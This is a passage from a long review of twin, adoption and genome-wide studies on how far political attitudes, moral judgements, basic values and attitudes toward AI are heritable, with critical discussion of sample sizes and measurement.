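This agreement between the two designs is encouraging but easy to overstate. The pooled average covers 19 measures, while the Minnesota figure covers only one. Separated twins are rare, so estimates from them have wide margins of error. Any similarity between the twins' separate homes would also make the .56 estimate too high.

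### Adoptive families

Twin studies can detect the effect of a shared environment, but they don't show that parents are responsible for it, since twins also share a school, a town and the period they grow up in. Adoption studies can measure parents' influence directly.

Willoughby and colleagues (2021), in *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes*, studied 394 adoptive and biological families. The sample is unusual because the children were over 30. Earlier research had left it unclear whether parents' influence on political attitudes lasts beyond adolescence, and by their thirties most people have had years away from home to drop their parents' opinions.

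Parents and children both completed scales for seven attitudes, which the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research in Psychological Science* lists as political orientation, authoritarianism, egalitarianism, retribution, religiousness, social liberalism and economic liberalism. Willoughby and colleagues found that, for most of the seven, both mothers and fathers passed on their attitudes genetically and non-genetically. Genetic effects were largest for religiousness and social liberalism, while the home that parents provided had the most influence on political orientation and egalitarianism.

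The result for political orientation fits the twin evidence. Of the seven attitudes, it is the closest to party identification and left-right placement, on which twin studies found little or no genetic influence. The result for egalitarianism is more surprising. When Minnesota twins answered four questions on economic equality in 2008, genes accounted for a large part of the differences in their answers and shared environment for no significant part. The scales may have covered different kinds of equality, or one of the findings may be due to chance. With 394 families compared on seven attitudes, the finding that parents matter is more secure than the ranking of the attitudes.

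Hatemi and colleagues had concluded from their extended twin data that direct teaching by parents accounts for little of the variation in attitudes. The adoption result may be compatible with this, although it seems to contradict it. Suppose adoptive parents and their grown children correlated at .20 on some attitude. With enough families, the correlation would be statistically significant, but one parent's attitude would account for only 4% (.20 squared) of the variation among the children. An adoption study can also estimate what parents pass on through upbringing without assuming, as the extended twin model does, that genetic effects stay the same with age, so where the two do conflict, the adoption result is probably the better guide to parental influence.

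### Voting and running for office

Sweden's population registers name both the birth parents and the adoptive parents of many adoptees, so researchers can compare the two influences on political behaviour in the same people. In *Prebirth Factors, Postbirth Factors, and Voting*, adoptees were more likely to vote if their birth parents voted and also if their adoptive parents did. The adoptive home mattered more for adoptees whose birth mothers did not vote, so the two influences do not simply add up, contrary to the usual modelling assumption.

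*It Runs in the Family* covers candidates in ten Swedish elections between 1982 and 2014. Among nearly two million people raised by their birth parents, 2.3% had stood for office at least once, mostly for municipal councils. Having a parent who had stood raised the chance by about 5.4 percentage points. Among about 10,000 adoptees, a birth parent's candidacy raised the chance by 3.5 points and an adoptive parent's by 3.4. The two effects sum to 6.9 points, which is not significantly different from the 5.4 for people raised by their birth parents.

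The even split does not hold for mothers and fathers separately. A birth father's candidacy raised an adoptee's chance of standing for office by 5.7 points, compared with 3.0 for an adoptive father's. A birth mother's candidacy raised it by 1.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, and an adoptive mother's by 5.9. The link between adoptive mothers and their daughters was especially strong, which the study attributes to role models. If genes explain the effect of birth parents, the small effect of birth mothers is odd, because they contribute as many genes as fathers and also provide the prenatal environment. The most likely reason is chance, since only 153 of the birth fathers and 220 of the birth mothers had ever stood.

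Agencies may also have matched some children to similar families. To check for this, the study left out cases in which the birth and adoptive parents lived in the same county, and the results did not change. The study also had military test results for the men. Those who scored higher on cognitive ability were more likely to stand for office, but allowing for cognitive ability and military aptitude did not reduce the influence of birth parents, so these tests don't seem to capture what birth parents pass on.

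It is debatable how much these findings have to do with values. The Swedish studies count it as transmission when a daughter runs for office with the conservative Moderates after her mother ran with the Social Democrats. They are good evidence that both heredity and upbringing affect whether people take part in politics, but they don't establish what people want from it.

### Authoritarianism and social dominance

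Right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) and social dominance orientation (SDO) predict many of the same opinions, including prejudice and nationalism. Psychologists have a long tradition of tracing both to childhood. In one influential account, strict and punitive parents teach a child that the world is dangerous, which leads to high RWA, while cold parents teach a child that the world is ruthlessly competitive, which leads to high SDO. If so, twins raised by the same parents should resemble each other on both scales, whether they are identical or fraternal.

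Kleppesto, Czajkowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* with 708 complete pairs of Norwegian twins aged 56 to 71. They also measured altruism and trust in other people. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Trait | Heritability | Shared environment | Non-shared environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWA | .32 (.16–.50) | .30 (.15–.44) | .37 (.32–.43) |
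| SDO | .30 (.13–.40) | .02 (0–.16) | .68 (.60–.76) |
| Trust | .25 (.06–.40) | .07 (0–.22) | .68 (.60–.77) |
| Altruism | .32 (.11–.46) | .08 (0–.26) | .60 (.52–.69) |

All four traits are about equally heritable, but the influence of shared environment is substantial for RWA and close to zero for SDO. Partner choice may explain some of the apparent shared environment for RWA. German couples correlate at .45 on RWA. If Norwegian couples do too, and the reason is that people choose partners with similar RWA, the heritability estimate would rise to about .39 and the shared environment estimate would fall to about .23, still far higher than for SDO.

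The evidence is therefore consistent with the childhood theory for RWA but counts against it for SDO. The theory's defenders could answer that parents treat each child differently, so coldness towards one twin would count as non-shared environment. But then the theory would no longer explain why SDO runs in families.

RWA and SDO correlated at .30, but their genetic correlation was .74. A genetic correlation of 1 would mean that the same genetic differences affect both traits, so the genetic influences on RWA and SDO overlap a great deal. People high on either scale also tended to be less trusting and slightly less altruistic, again for mostly genetic reasons. The altruism result calls for some caution because the scale covered only five deeds, such as giving blood, and its internal consistency was low (alpha = .42), since people who give blood do not necessarily give money to strangers.

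The German study by Kandler and colleagues provides more evidence about where the shared environment comes from, because it includes 435 brothers and sisters of the twins and about 2,000 parents. Data from these relatives made it possible to distinguish what parents pass on non-genetically from influences that only twins share. The study found both for RWA. Passive gene-environment correlation, in which parents provide both the genes and the home, accounted for 17% of the variance in RWA after correction for measurement error. For SDO, neither parental transmission nor passive correlation was significant, which left genes, influences shared only by twins, and influences specific to one person.

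After correction for error, non-shared environment accounted for 14% of the variance in RWA and 37% in SDO. The total genetic share was similar for both. The genetic effects on SDO were additive, while RWA also showed non-additive effects, which Hatemi and colleagues had found little sign of in political attitudes.

These percentages are less certain than they look. Each scale had only four items, so the correction for error had to remove a great deal of noise, and the statistical models behind it missed the study's own threshold for adequate fit on one of its two fit measures. The Norwegian survey used 15 items for RWA and 16 for SDO, with alphas of .75 and .85. If we correct its figures for unreliability simply by dividing by alpha, non-shared environment comes to about 16% for RWA, close to the German figure, but about 62% for SDO, far above the German 37%.

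Estimates for SDO have varied even within Germany. In an earlier study, Kandler, Bell and Riemann combined twins' own answers with reports from people who knew them. After correction for error, identical and fraternal twins correlated at .88 and .60 on RWA, but at .66 and .62 on SDO. The classic formulas give a heritability of .56 for RWA and only .08 for SDO. They also give a shared environment estimate of .58 for SDO, compared with .02 in Norway. The heritability of SDO is still uncertain, though most studies put it at around 30%, compared with 30% to 50% for RWA.

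Kandler and colleagues suggest that RWA runs more strongly in families than SDO because it concerns cohesion within a group. Religious families may teach obedience and discipline through their practices, and couples who disagree about such things are likely to quarrel, so people look for partners who share their outlook. SDO concerns rivalry between groups, which seldom comes up in family life. This is a reasonable guess, but the study did not test it, and couples may instead be choosing each other for their religion.

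### The age at which genetic differences appear

Several studies suggest that genes have little influence on political attitudes until adulthood. Eaves and colleagues compared twins aged 9 to 75. According to Schwabe and colleagues, the study found no sign of genetic influence on conservatism before the age of 20, but after 20, identical twins were significantly more alike than fraternal twins. In 2009, Hatemi and colleagues likewise found minimal genetic variance in adolescents' liberalism or conservatism and a substantial amount after 21.

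The usual explanation is that parents largely choose a teenager's political environment, whereas adults choose surroundings that strengthen their own genetic leanings. If so, genetic variance should grow with age and passive gene-environment correlation should fade.

Kandler and colleagues registered both predictions before testing them on twins who were on average 15, 21 and 27 years old, and neither was confirmed. The genetic share of the variance did not differ significantly between the age groups for RWA or SDO, and nor did passive correlation. For RWA, the influence of the environment that only twins share did grow, from negligible in the youngest group to significant in the older ones, although under the theory family influences should weaken once people move out. The researchers suggest that adult twins talk more about politics, with each other and with mutual friends.

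A null result like this one is weak evidence that nothing changes. Each age group contained only about 700 to 1,100 twins, and the researchers say they had limited power to detect differences. The genetic share for SDO tended to rise, but not significantly. The groups differed in birth year as well as age, so something that affected only people born in the early 1990s could have masked a true effect of age.

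A different explanation is that people have to know something about politics to answer the Wilson-Patterson questionnaire consistently. Schwabe and colleagues point out that someone who marks "?" next to "Busing", the American policy of transporting pupils to desegregate schools, may not know what the word means. Kalmoe and Johnson found that political views were much more heritable among adults who knew more about politics. PsyPost's *New research indicates political knowledge facilitates the expression of innate ideological predispositions* gives their heritability estimates as 74% for the most knowledgeable twins and 29% for the less knowledgeable half. Kalmoe interprets this to mean that people need knowledge to turn a general leaning into a coherent set of opinions. Random answers from people who know little would also lower the heritability estimates, and the two explanations are hard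 to tell apart.

Most 15-year-olds know less about politics than they will at 25. That alone could make conservatism look unheritable in adolescence, even if the underlying leanings were already there. Teenagers can answer the RWA scale without knowing about politics, since it asks about things like whether obedience and discipline are the keys to a good life. This would explain why Kandler and colleagues found no rise in heritability with age where earlier researchers did. It also fits a German study by Hufer and colleagues, in which the genetic share did rise between adolescence and young adulthood. That study measured left-right orientation, which means little to people who don't follow politics. Researchers could settle the question by giving the same people both kinds of scale and a test of political knowledge, first as teenagers and again ten years later.

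For voting, the change with age seems to continue well beyond the twenties. Oskarsson and colleagues studied turnout among Swedish adoptees in three national elections and found that adoptive parents' influence was greatest at age 18, while birth parents' influence was greatest at age 50.

### Which attitudes, and whose

Nobody has compared all of these attitudes in one sample with one design, so any ranking is rough. Religiousness and social liberalism seem to be among the most heritable, followed closely by general conservatism in adults, with most estimates between .40 and .65. RWA comes next. SDO, trust and altruism are lower, at around .30, partly because short scales measure them badly. Party identification and left-right placement are lowest. Upbringing most clearly affects these political labels, RWA and perhaps egalitarianism, and in Sweden whether people vote or stand for office.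 Abortion and sexual morality, on which a single set of values for AI would be most contentious, are in the more heritable group, which may not be a coincidence.

All of this evidence comes from democracies, mostly from the United States, Australia, Germany and Scandinavia. Samples can be narrow even within these countries. Kleppesto and colleagues describe their Norwegian twins as culturally homogeneous, with fairly similar incomes and education, and warn that estimates may differ in other cultures. Such uniform surroundings can raise heritability.

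Heritability can vary even between families in one country. *Genetic influence on political interest is stronger in high-income families* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study in which genes had more influence on adolescents' interest in politics if their families were wealthy. If family income can make a difference, it would be rash to apply the figure of .40 to Nigeria or Pakistan. In a country where leaving the majority religion is dangerous, for example, people with very different leanings may give the same answers about God, so the heritability of religiousness could be much lower than in Minnesota.

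Premise 2 of the diversity argument therefore has good support among adults in a few rich countries, at least for attitudes. The argument's conclusion is about all of humanity, but most people live in places where none of these researchers collected data. Political differences there may well be partly genetic too, since it would be strange if genes affected temperament only in the West, but there is little basis for estimating how much.

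## Twin studies of moral judgement and basic values

Twin researchers have asked people about politics far more often than about right and wrong or what matters most to them in life. But the diversity argument is about values, which could be more or less heritable than the policies a person supports. The first study to test the heritability of moral foundations found almost none, which surprised the political scientists who ran it and started an argument about how to measure morality.

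### The dispute over moral foundations

According to moral foundations theory, people judge acts by quick intuitions that evolved to solve social problems. Everyone has intuitions about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, but people differ in how strongly they feel each one, and in the theory these differences partly explain the divide between left and right. If the theory is correct, the strength of a person's intuitions should be fairly stable and partly heritable, and changes in it should lead to changes in political views. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Study shakes foundation of morals’ role in political ideology* reports that Kevin Smith, a political scientist, set out to show that all of this was true.

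Smith, Alford and colleagues found no significant heritability for any moral foundation in *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations* (2017). Australian twins had answered questions about the foundations around 2008, when about 250 pairs took part, and again around 2010. Their scores changed a good deal in those two years, with an average correlation of .33 between the first and second scores, compared with .72 for ideology. These changes did little to explain changes in their political attitudes.

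Jonathan Haidt, who helped create the theory, reviewed an earlier draft in 2014 and later put the review online. In *Are moral foundations heritable?*, he praised the design but thought the first questionnaire was too poor to test anything. Smith's team had no official short version to use in 2008, so they chose ten items, two for each foundation. All ten asked how relevant some consideration was to the respondent's thinking, a format that less educated people find difficult. The theory's developers had left three of the ten out of their standard questionnaire because they did not improve its reliability.

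Haidt tested the effect of using fewer items on the answers of 28,596 people who had completed a longer version. Cronbach's alpha averaged .74 with the standard six items per foundation, .71 with four, and .53 with the two that Smith's team used. The average correlation with self-described ideology fell from .45 to .29. Smith's team had measured ideology with 23 items, so ideology was bound to look more stable and more heritable than the foundations.

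The team had tried to show that two items were enough. In another dataset, their two-item scores correlated at .73 to .88 with scores based on four items. But the four items included the two, and Haidt used four columns of random digits to show how much this overlap could inflate the correlation. The average of the first two columns correlated at .74 with the average of all four (the expected figure is about .71), so random data would produce a correlation close to the lower end of the team's range.

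Haidt's conclusion that the data could reveal nothing about stability seems too strong, because Haidt's own figures allow a rough check. If alpha was .53 in the first survey and .71 in the second, which used a better questionnaire, perfectly stable foundations would have produced a correlation of about .61, the square root of .53 × .71. The actual correlation was .33, little more than half of that. Poor measurement accounts for much of the apparent instability, but probably not all of it.

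Smith and Hatemi (2020), in *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?*, reanalysed the same data and tried to push the heritability up. They ignored sex differences and the division into five foundations. They also removed every item on which fraternal twins were at least as alike as identical twins, which guarantees some heritability. Their estimates still reached only .12 to .14 for the ten-item questionnaire and .23 to .24 for the 20-item one, and models without any genetic influence fitted just as well.

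Two years later, Zakharin and Bates (2022) reported much higher figures from two twin studies with 2,020 people in total. They estimated heritability at 49% for individualising concerns (care and fairness) and 66% for binding concerns (loyalty, authority and purity). Their model also needed a third factor for how strongly people endorse moral concerns of every kind, with an estimated heritability of 40%.

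### Why the estimates differ

These results contradict each other less than they seem to. The confidence intervals in the 2017 study often ran from 0 to about .5, so the data were compatible with no heritability and with a heritability as high as that of most political attitudes. The sample was too small to give much narrower intervals. With 125 pairs of each kind of twin, the margin of error around a heritability of .34 is nearly three times as wide as with 1,000 pairs of each, and wide enough to include zero.

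The low retest correlation also limits the heritability of a simple score, because people would not normally resemble their identical twins more than they resemble themselves two years later. If people's scores on the two occasions correlate at .33, the correlation between identical twins, and therefore the heritability, is unlikely to be much above .33. For ideology, the same limit would be .72.

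Zakharin and Bates avoided much of this problem by estimating the heritability of latent factors, which represent what several scales have in common. Someone who misreads a question about loyalty does not usually make a matching mistake about purity, so random error mostly drops out. Their 66% is therefore the heritability of what the loyalty, authority and purity scales share, not of scores on any one scale. If this binding factor accounted for half of the variance in authority scores, its genetic part would contribute 66% of that half, or 33% of the total. A heritability of 33% for a single score is well within the range that Smith's team could not rule out.

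The general factor is harder to interpret, because some people give high ratings to almost everything. Haidt found that all 20 relevance items had an alpha of .85 when treated as one scale, although they cover five different concerns, while the 20 items asking for agreement with moral statements had an alpha of .73. Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023) also found, in *Measuring Morality*, that a model fits the questionnaire data much better when it separates these two kinds of item, using samples totalling 464,229 people. Zakharin and Bates (2021) had labelled a similar factor "general/acquiescence", acquiescence being a tendency to agree with whatever one reads. Some of the 40% may therefore be the heritability of people's habits in answering questionnaires. This matters less for the individualising and binding factors, because the general factor should absorb most of the effect of those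 habits.

It is also unclear whether each of the five foundations has its own genetic influences. Zakharin and Bates found influences specific to care, fairness and purity, but not to loyalty or authority. They suggest that people may learn the difference between loyalty and authority, but consider it equally plausible that their shortened questionnaires and limited sample could not detect genetic influences specific to these two.

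Other twin samples give different rankings. In 273 German pairs, latent-variable estimates of heritability were 76% for care and 44% for fairness. Differences in loyalty and authority appeared to come mainly from the environment, with shared environment accounting for 26% of the variance in loyalty and 33% in authority. Purity was in between, with a heritability of 22%. A study of 162 pairs in Beijing found the reverse: identical twins were no more alike than strangers on care or fairness, while authority seemed modestly heritable, at 23%. Heritability can differ between Germany and China, but chance is the simpler explanation, since samples this small could produce such a reversal.

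Broad moral concerns are probably partly heritable. Haidt adds that nearly every aspect of personality, including compassion, is heritable to some degree, so it would be strange if moral concerns were the exception. It is still uncertain how large the effect is and whether each foundation has its own genetic influences. A study that gave the full questionnaire to several thousand pairs of twins on two occasions would answer most of these questions, but nobody has done one yet.

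A larger sample would not show what people inherit, however, because twin correlations from a single survey fit two opposing accounts of how ideology relates to moral foundations. In 2019 Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith argued that people's political beliefs predict their moral foundations, rather than the other way round. If a conservative endorses obedience partly because conservatives are expected to, the authority scale would be heritable simply because conservatism is. Haidt thinks ideology is a social identity built on the foundations, and that people can change their ideology without changing their foundations.

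### Dilemmas and utilitarian principles

Smith and Hatemi also measured morality by giving Australian twins moral dilemmas. Psychologists use such dilemmas to test dual-process theory, which explains moral judgement as a contest between emotional reactions and deliberate reasoning. In the best-known example, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone pushes a man into its path. Most people refuse to push him, and the theory attributes this to a gut reaction against harming someone directly. The twins' responses showed consistent and significant heritability.

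The same researchers found little genetic influence with one instrument and clear genetic influence with another, probably because the two require different kinds of answers. People responding to a dilemma judge a particular act, while those answering a relevance item report how they generally decide what is wrong. Haidt concedes that people's theories about their own thinking may be inaccurate. An early draft of the 2017 paper suggested that either people are not born with moral value systems or the questionnaire fails to capture them fully. The dilemma findings favour the second explanation.

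People's answers to moral dilemmas may not be a good guide to how they act. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) told people that five mice were about to get an electric shock, which they could divert to a single mouse by pressing a button. People's answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed it. Genes may therefore influence how people answer dilemmas without having the same influence on what they do.

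Dilemmas also cover only instrumental harm. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale adds impartial beneficence, or equal concern for everyone. Kahane and colleagues' items for impartial beneficence include the statements that people should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs it and that failing to help someone is just as wrong as actively harming them.

The psychologist Timothy Bates gave this scale to members of the Brisbane Adolescent Twin Study, 439 of them identical twins and 627 fraternal. *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports a heritability of 58% for impartial beneficence, 42% for instrumental harm and 52% for the whole scale, with minimal influence from the shared environment. The genetic influences on the two parts were largely separate, so someone genetically inclined to treat strangers and relatives alike is not especially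 likely to accept torture for a good cause.

That separation fits what Kahane and colleagues had found in the general population, where impartial beneficence was associated with empathy and religiosity, and instrumental harm with psychopathic traits. Among moral philosophers, however, the two were closely associated with each other. Perhaps studying utilitarianism persuades people to accept both as parts of one theory, or perhaps people who already accept both are more likely to become philosophers. If studying the theory is the reason, then argument can lead people to combine two leanings that have separate genetic influences.

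A low score on this scale does not make someone a Kantian, although the title of Bates's paper presents the study as one of "Utilitarian versus Kantian moral philosophy". Someone might reject the duty to give up a kidney out of selfishness, devotion to family, or a belief that bodies are sacred. The study does measure how far people think we should favour those close to us, and almost anyone would call disagreement about that a disagreement about values. The heritability estimate of 58% is as high as those for most political attitudes, but it comes from one sample in one country, and Bates acknowledges that it may not hold in other cultures.

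### Basic values in adults and children

The values in Schwartz's questionnaires are closest to those the diversity argument concerns. Researchers often reduce them to two contrasts. One is between self-transcendence (concern for the welfare of others and nature) and self-enhancement (power and achievement). The other is between openness to change (independence and novelty) and conservation (tradition, conformity and security).

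In *Beyond culture and the family*, Twito and Knafo-Noam reviewed all the published twin studies of human values and sorted the results under these four headings. In most studies and for most values, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins, which indicates a genetic contribution. The review provides broader evidence than any single study of moral foundations can. It also covers both contrasts, so its result does not merely restate a finding about conservatism.

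Some of the evidence comes from young children. Knafo and Spinath, in *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values*, used the Portrait Values Questionnaire to measure the values of 271 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11. Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam, in *Values in Middle Childhood*, studied 174 pairs of seven-year-old twins in Israel. They point out that children already differ in their priorities well before adolescence, although theories of how people acquire values often treat adolescence as the decisive period and family and culture as the sources.

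In a study of 399 twin pairs aged 7 to 11 and their parents, children's values resembled their parents' mainly because they shared genes. The study found no evidence that parents had any further influence on which values their children put first. The largest source of differences in values was the environment that family members do not share. The estimate for that environment also includes measurement error, and seven-year-olds may well answer questions about values somewhat erratically.

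Finding that basic values are already partly heritable at age seven would support the idea that teenagers' conservatism looks unheritable only because they know too little about politics to express leanings they already have. Testing this properly would require following the same children for about 15 years to see whether their early values predict their later politics and whether genes explain the connection.

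### Fairness, religion and drugs

Questionnaire answers have no financial consequences, so some researchers have had twins play games for real money. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. People often reject small offers, in effect paying to punish someone they consider unfair. Wallace, Cesarini and colleagues (2007) had Swedish twins play this game. They attributed more than 40% of the variation in rejections to genes and found no significant effect of the shared environment.

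Heritability estimates from the trust game were lower. In this game, one player decides how much money to send to a stranger, the experimenter increases the sum, and the stranger decides how much to send back. Cesarini, Dawes and colleagues (2008) ran it with twins in Sweden and the United States and estimated heritability at 10% to 20%, both for sending money and for returning it. Kleppesto and colleagues used a questionnaire and estimated 25% for trust. A few decisions in a laboratory are probably a noisier measure than several questions about how people feel in general, so the gap may not reflect a real difference in heritability.

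Sensitivity to unfairness also appears to take two forms. In a twin study, Eftedal and colleagues identified a principled form, in which people object to all injustice, and an opportunistic form, in which they are quick to see themselves as victims and slow to see themselves as culprits. They estimated heritability at 45% for the principled form and 69% for the opportunistic form. Both share genetic influences with other traits, including altruism, trust and social dominance orientation. A scale that measures only how people react to their own losses would not distinguish someone who objects to an unfair rule on principle from someone who objects because they are losing out.

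Waller, Kojetin and colleagues (1990) studied Minnesota twins raised apart and attributed about half of the variance in religious interests, attitudes and values to genes. Which religion people belong to depends mostly on their social environment. If a Catholic family raised one identical twin and a Lutheran family raised the other, both could become devout, but one would probably be Catholic and the other Lutheran. This may be the clearest case in which genes affect how much something matters to people while upbringing determines what they believe.

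The Association for Psychological Science's *Sex, Drugs, and Genes* describes a study in which twins judged people who used recreational drugs and reported their own openness to sex without commitment. Moral views about drug use and openness to casual sex were each about 50% heritable, and the rest of the variation was associated with experiences the twins did not share. People who were more open to casual sex tended to condemn drug use less, and genes accounted for about three-quarters of this link.

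One explanation is that people associate drugs with promiscuity, so those who rely on committed relationships have an interest in condemning both. If so, part of the disagreement about drugs comes from a conflict between ways of life, and it could persist even if everyone accepted the same facts about the health risks. A general dislike of risk or rule-breaking might also explain the link, without any such conflict.

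### Attitudes towards AI

*Born to Fear the Machine?* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025) is the twin study closest to the subject of the diversity argument. It measured negative attitudes to AI agents, a term the researchers use for both robots and software such as voice assistants. The participants were 162 pairs of twins in Beijing aged 25 to 35, with 98 identical pairs and 64 same-sex fraternal pairs. These are the Beijing twins whose answers about care and fairness showed no family resemblance.

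Four of the seven attitudes seemed heritable. The first column of figures comes from the researchers' preferred models, which assume that the shared environment has no effect. The second comes from models that allow for such an effect. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Attitude | Heritability, assuming no shared environment | Heritability, allowing for shared environment |
|---|---|---|
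| Personal unease around robots | .27 (.10–.43) | .16 (0–.43) |
| Worry about what robots do to society | .32 (.15–.47) | .32 (0–.47) |
| Fear of losing control of AI | .28 (.09–.46) | .28 (0–.46) |
| Feeling at ease with robots | .49 (.33–.61) | .49 (.04–.61) |

When the models allow for a shared environment, three of the four ranges include zero. For all four attitudes, a model with no genetic influence fitted the data almost as well, with no statistically significant difference. Smith and Hatemi found the same pattern in their reanalysis of moral foundations and took it as a lack of evidence for heritability, whereas Tan and colleagues report that attitudes to AI are heritable. Tan and colleagues' data do show that something makes twins alike in these attitudes. Genes are the likelier cause, because the best estimate for the shared environment was zero for three of the four attitudes,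 but a sample of this size cannot establish that.

Identical twins were not significantly more alike than fraternal twins in the other three attitudes, which were fear of losing jobs to AI, anxiety about learning to use it, and discomfort with humanoid robots. Tan and colleagues suggest that experience and education matter more for these, but caution that their sample was small and that genes may still play some part.

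People who cared more about authority also tended to be more afraid of losing control of AI, though the correlation was only .23. Shared genetic influences accounted for about half of it. The researchers think that people who value social order may see AI as a threat to the existing hierarchy. A habit of agreeing with every statement probably doesn't explain the correlation, because it would probably also have linked authority to the other worries about robots, and they were not linked.

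Tan and colleagues don't know how far these attitudes are specific to AI. Someone who is wary of robots might be equally wary of foreigners, banks or any new technology, and the study included no comparable questions about them. The results also provide little evidence about which values people want an AI to have. For example, one item was about feeling relaxed with a robot in the house, and someone who would not feel relaxed may object to the robot being there at all, whatever its values.

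## DNA evidence and the paths from genes to values

Twin studies can show that genes affect people's values, but researchers need DNA data to identify those genes and explain how they have that effect. So far, DNA studies support the view that political attitudes are partly heritable, though their estimates are lower than those from twin studies. They also suggest that much of what people inherit is not itself a value.

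### How genome-wide studies work

Any two people have the same DNA at the vast majority of positions. Where they differ, it is usually by a single letter, and geneticists call such a position a SNP (single-nucleotide polymorphism). Most SNPs come in two versions. Everyone inherits one copy from each parent, so a person can have zero, one or two copies of the rarer version. A typical test measures about a million SNPs and costs roughly $30 per person, according to *Social-Science Genomics* by Benjamin, Cesarini and colleagues.

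In a genome-wide association study (GWAS), researchers take each SNP in turn and estimate how much a trait rises or falls, on average, with each extra copy. A million tests at the usual threshold of p < .05 would produce about 50,000 false positives, so researchers normally accept a result only if p is below .00000005. Most effects are tiny. To predict a trait, researchers add them up into a polygenic score:

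score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Here x is the number of copies a person has of each variant, and β is the estimated effect of one copy.

However, β may not measure a direct effect of the variant. Suppose people in the north of a country have more copies of some variant, and also vote for the left because the north has mines and strong unions. The variant will then predict left-wing votes even if it has no effect on voting (population stratification). A variant may also affect children through their parents' behaviour (genetic nurture). For example, it may have kept the parents at school for longer, so that they filled the house with books and their children did well too.

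Comparing siblings removes both problems. Siblings have the same parents, ancestry and home town, and chance determines which of a parent's two copies of a gene each child receives. If siblings with a variant tend to be more left-wing than those without it, the variant or something close to it on the chromosome is probably the cause. Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues (2025), in *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations*, write the association between a variant and a trait as β = δ + α, where δ is the direct effect of a person's own variant and α is the part that comes from everything else. Family data isolate δ, whereas ordinary GWAS estimate β. Family estimates are less precise because there is only half as much genetic variation within families as in the whole population.

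### What DNA studies of politics have found

In 2011 *A genome-wide analysis of liberal and conservative political attitudes* reported on 13,000 people who had given DNA and answered 50 questions about society and politics. It pointed to several chromosome regions but could not establish which variants mattered. Three years later Hatemi's team, in the same paper that pooled 12,000 pairs of twins, ran a GWAS on 11,388 people from Australia and Sweden and found no SNP that passed the significance threshold.

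That is about what we should expect from a sample of this size. A variant would have to explain about 0.35% of the differences in ideology to have an 80% chance of being detected among 11,388 people. The first variants found for education explained about 0.02% each, and it takes around 200,000 people to find variants that weak. Benjamin, Cesarini and colleagues had already warned in *The genetic architecture of economic and political preferences* (2012) that most published genetic studies of such traits were far too small, which implies that many of the positive findings were false.

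The same researchers found better evidence by testing, in effect, whether strangers with slightly more similar DNA also have slightly more similar preferences, rather than looking for particular variants. From this they estimated that common SNPs could in principle explain about half of the heritability that twin and family studies report.

Researchers have since used polygenic scores for other traits, such as education and cognitive performance, which much larger GWAS had made possible. *Genetic variations help explain the link between cognitive ability and liberalism* (Dolan, 2024) describes a study of American siblings in which Tobias Edwards and colleagues used both scores. The sibling with the higher score tended to be more liberal and less authoritarian, as did the sibling with the higher IQ. Scores and IQ each predicted all six political scales, which included egalitarianism, religiousness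 and fiscal conservatism.

The sample was small, with 82 pairs of biological siblings, 96 pairs of adopted siblings and 35 mixed pairs. Only the biological siblings provide the random comparison described above. Two adopted children in one home have different birth parents, so their scores may differ because of ancestry. With 82 pairs, a correlation has to reach about .22 to be statistically significant. Edwards adds that some of the variants in the scores may influence politics without affecting intelligence.

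In 2021 Christopher Dawes and colleagues found that the education score predicted who votes in three American samples and one Swedish one. The link was strongest in American midterms and elections to the European Parliament, which get less coverage and so take more effort from voters. Comparisons within families indicated that people's own genes had a direct effect. Schooling and cognitive ability together accounted for 41% to 63% of the link between the score and turnout.

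Dawes and colleagues also found signs of genetic nurture for the midterm and European elections, but this finding is less secure. As *Interpreting population- and family-based genome-wide association studies in the presence of confounding* points out, chance determines only which of the parents' variants a child inherits. The parents' variants themselves still correlate with region, ancestry and choice of partner, and any of these could look like an effect of upbringing.

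*The genetics of political participation*, which used data on more than 50,000 Americans and Swedes, reports that polygenic scores for health and psychological traits, not just education, predict participation, even within families. Genes that make some people too ill to vote would make participation heritable even if views of civic duty were not inherited.

### Why DNA estimates are lower than twin estimates

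If common SNPs account for only half of the heritability in twin studies, then either the tests miss some of the relevant DNA or the twin estimates are too high. Ordinary SNP tests miss most rare variants. In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed the whole genomes of 347,630 people in the UK Biobank, a large health database. On average across 34 traits and diseases, common variants captured 68% of the heritability estimated from family trees and rare variants captured another 20%, leaving about 12% unaccounted for.

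But family trees are a different benchmark from twins. *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, a blog post on these results, compares the sequencing study with two others that used different methods and finds an average heritability of about 30% in each. A 2015 review by Polderman and colleagues of twin studies covering 17,804 traits found an average of 49%. The traits differed, so the averages are only roughly comparable. *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* notes that people on both sides of the dispute think the sequencing study settled it but disagree about what it showed. The view that DNA would never account for the heritability seen in families was wrong, but there is still a case that twin studies exaggerate heritability.

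DNA estimates can also be too high. Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues combined family data from 17 groups of participants and compared direct effects with ordinary GWAS effects for 30 traits. The two were imperfectly correlated for 27 of them, probably because of population stratification. For education the correlation was .69, so an ordinary education score could capture at best about half (.69²) of the variance due to direct effects. They also found that partner choice had inflated DNA-based heritability for five traits. Partner choice lowers twin estimates, so the true gap between twin and DNA estimates could be wider than it looks for traits on which couples are very alike.

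Results for cognitive ability have varied. In 2019, *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction* reported that polygenic scores predicted differences in IQ and school achievement 60% less well within families than between them. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (Wolfram and colleagues, 2026) found a reduction of only about 12%, using a newly built score and 4,642 pairs of British siblings, plus 736 pairs from a second group. The newer result makes it more likely that the cognitive score reflects effects of people's own genes, which matters for the political studies that use such scores.

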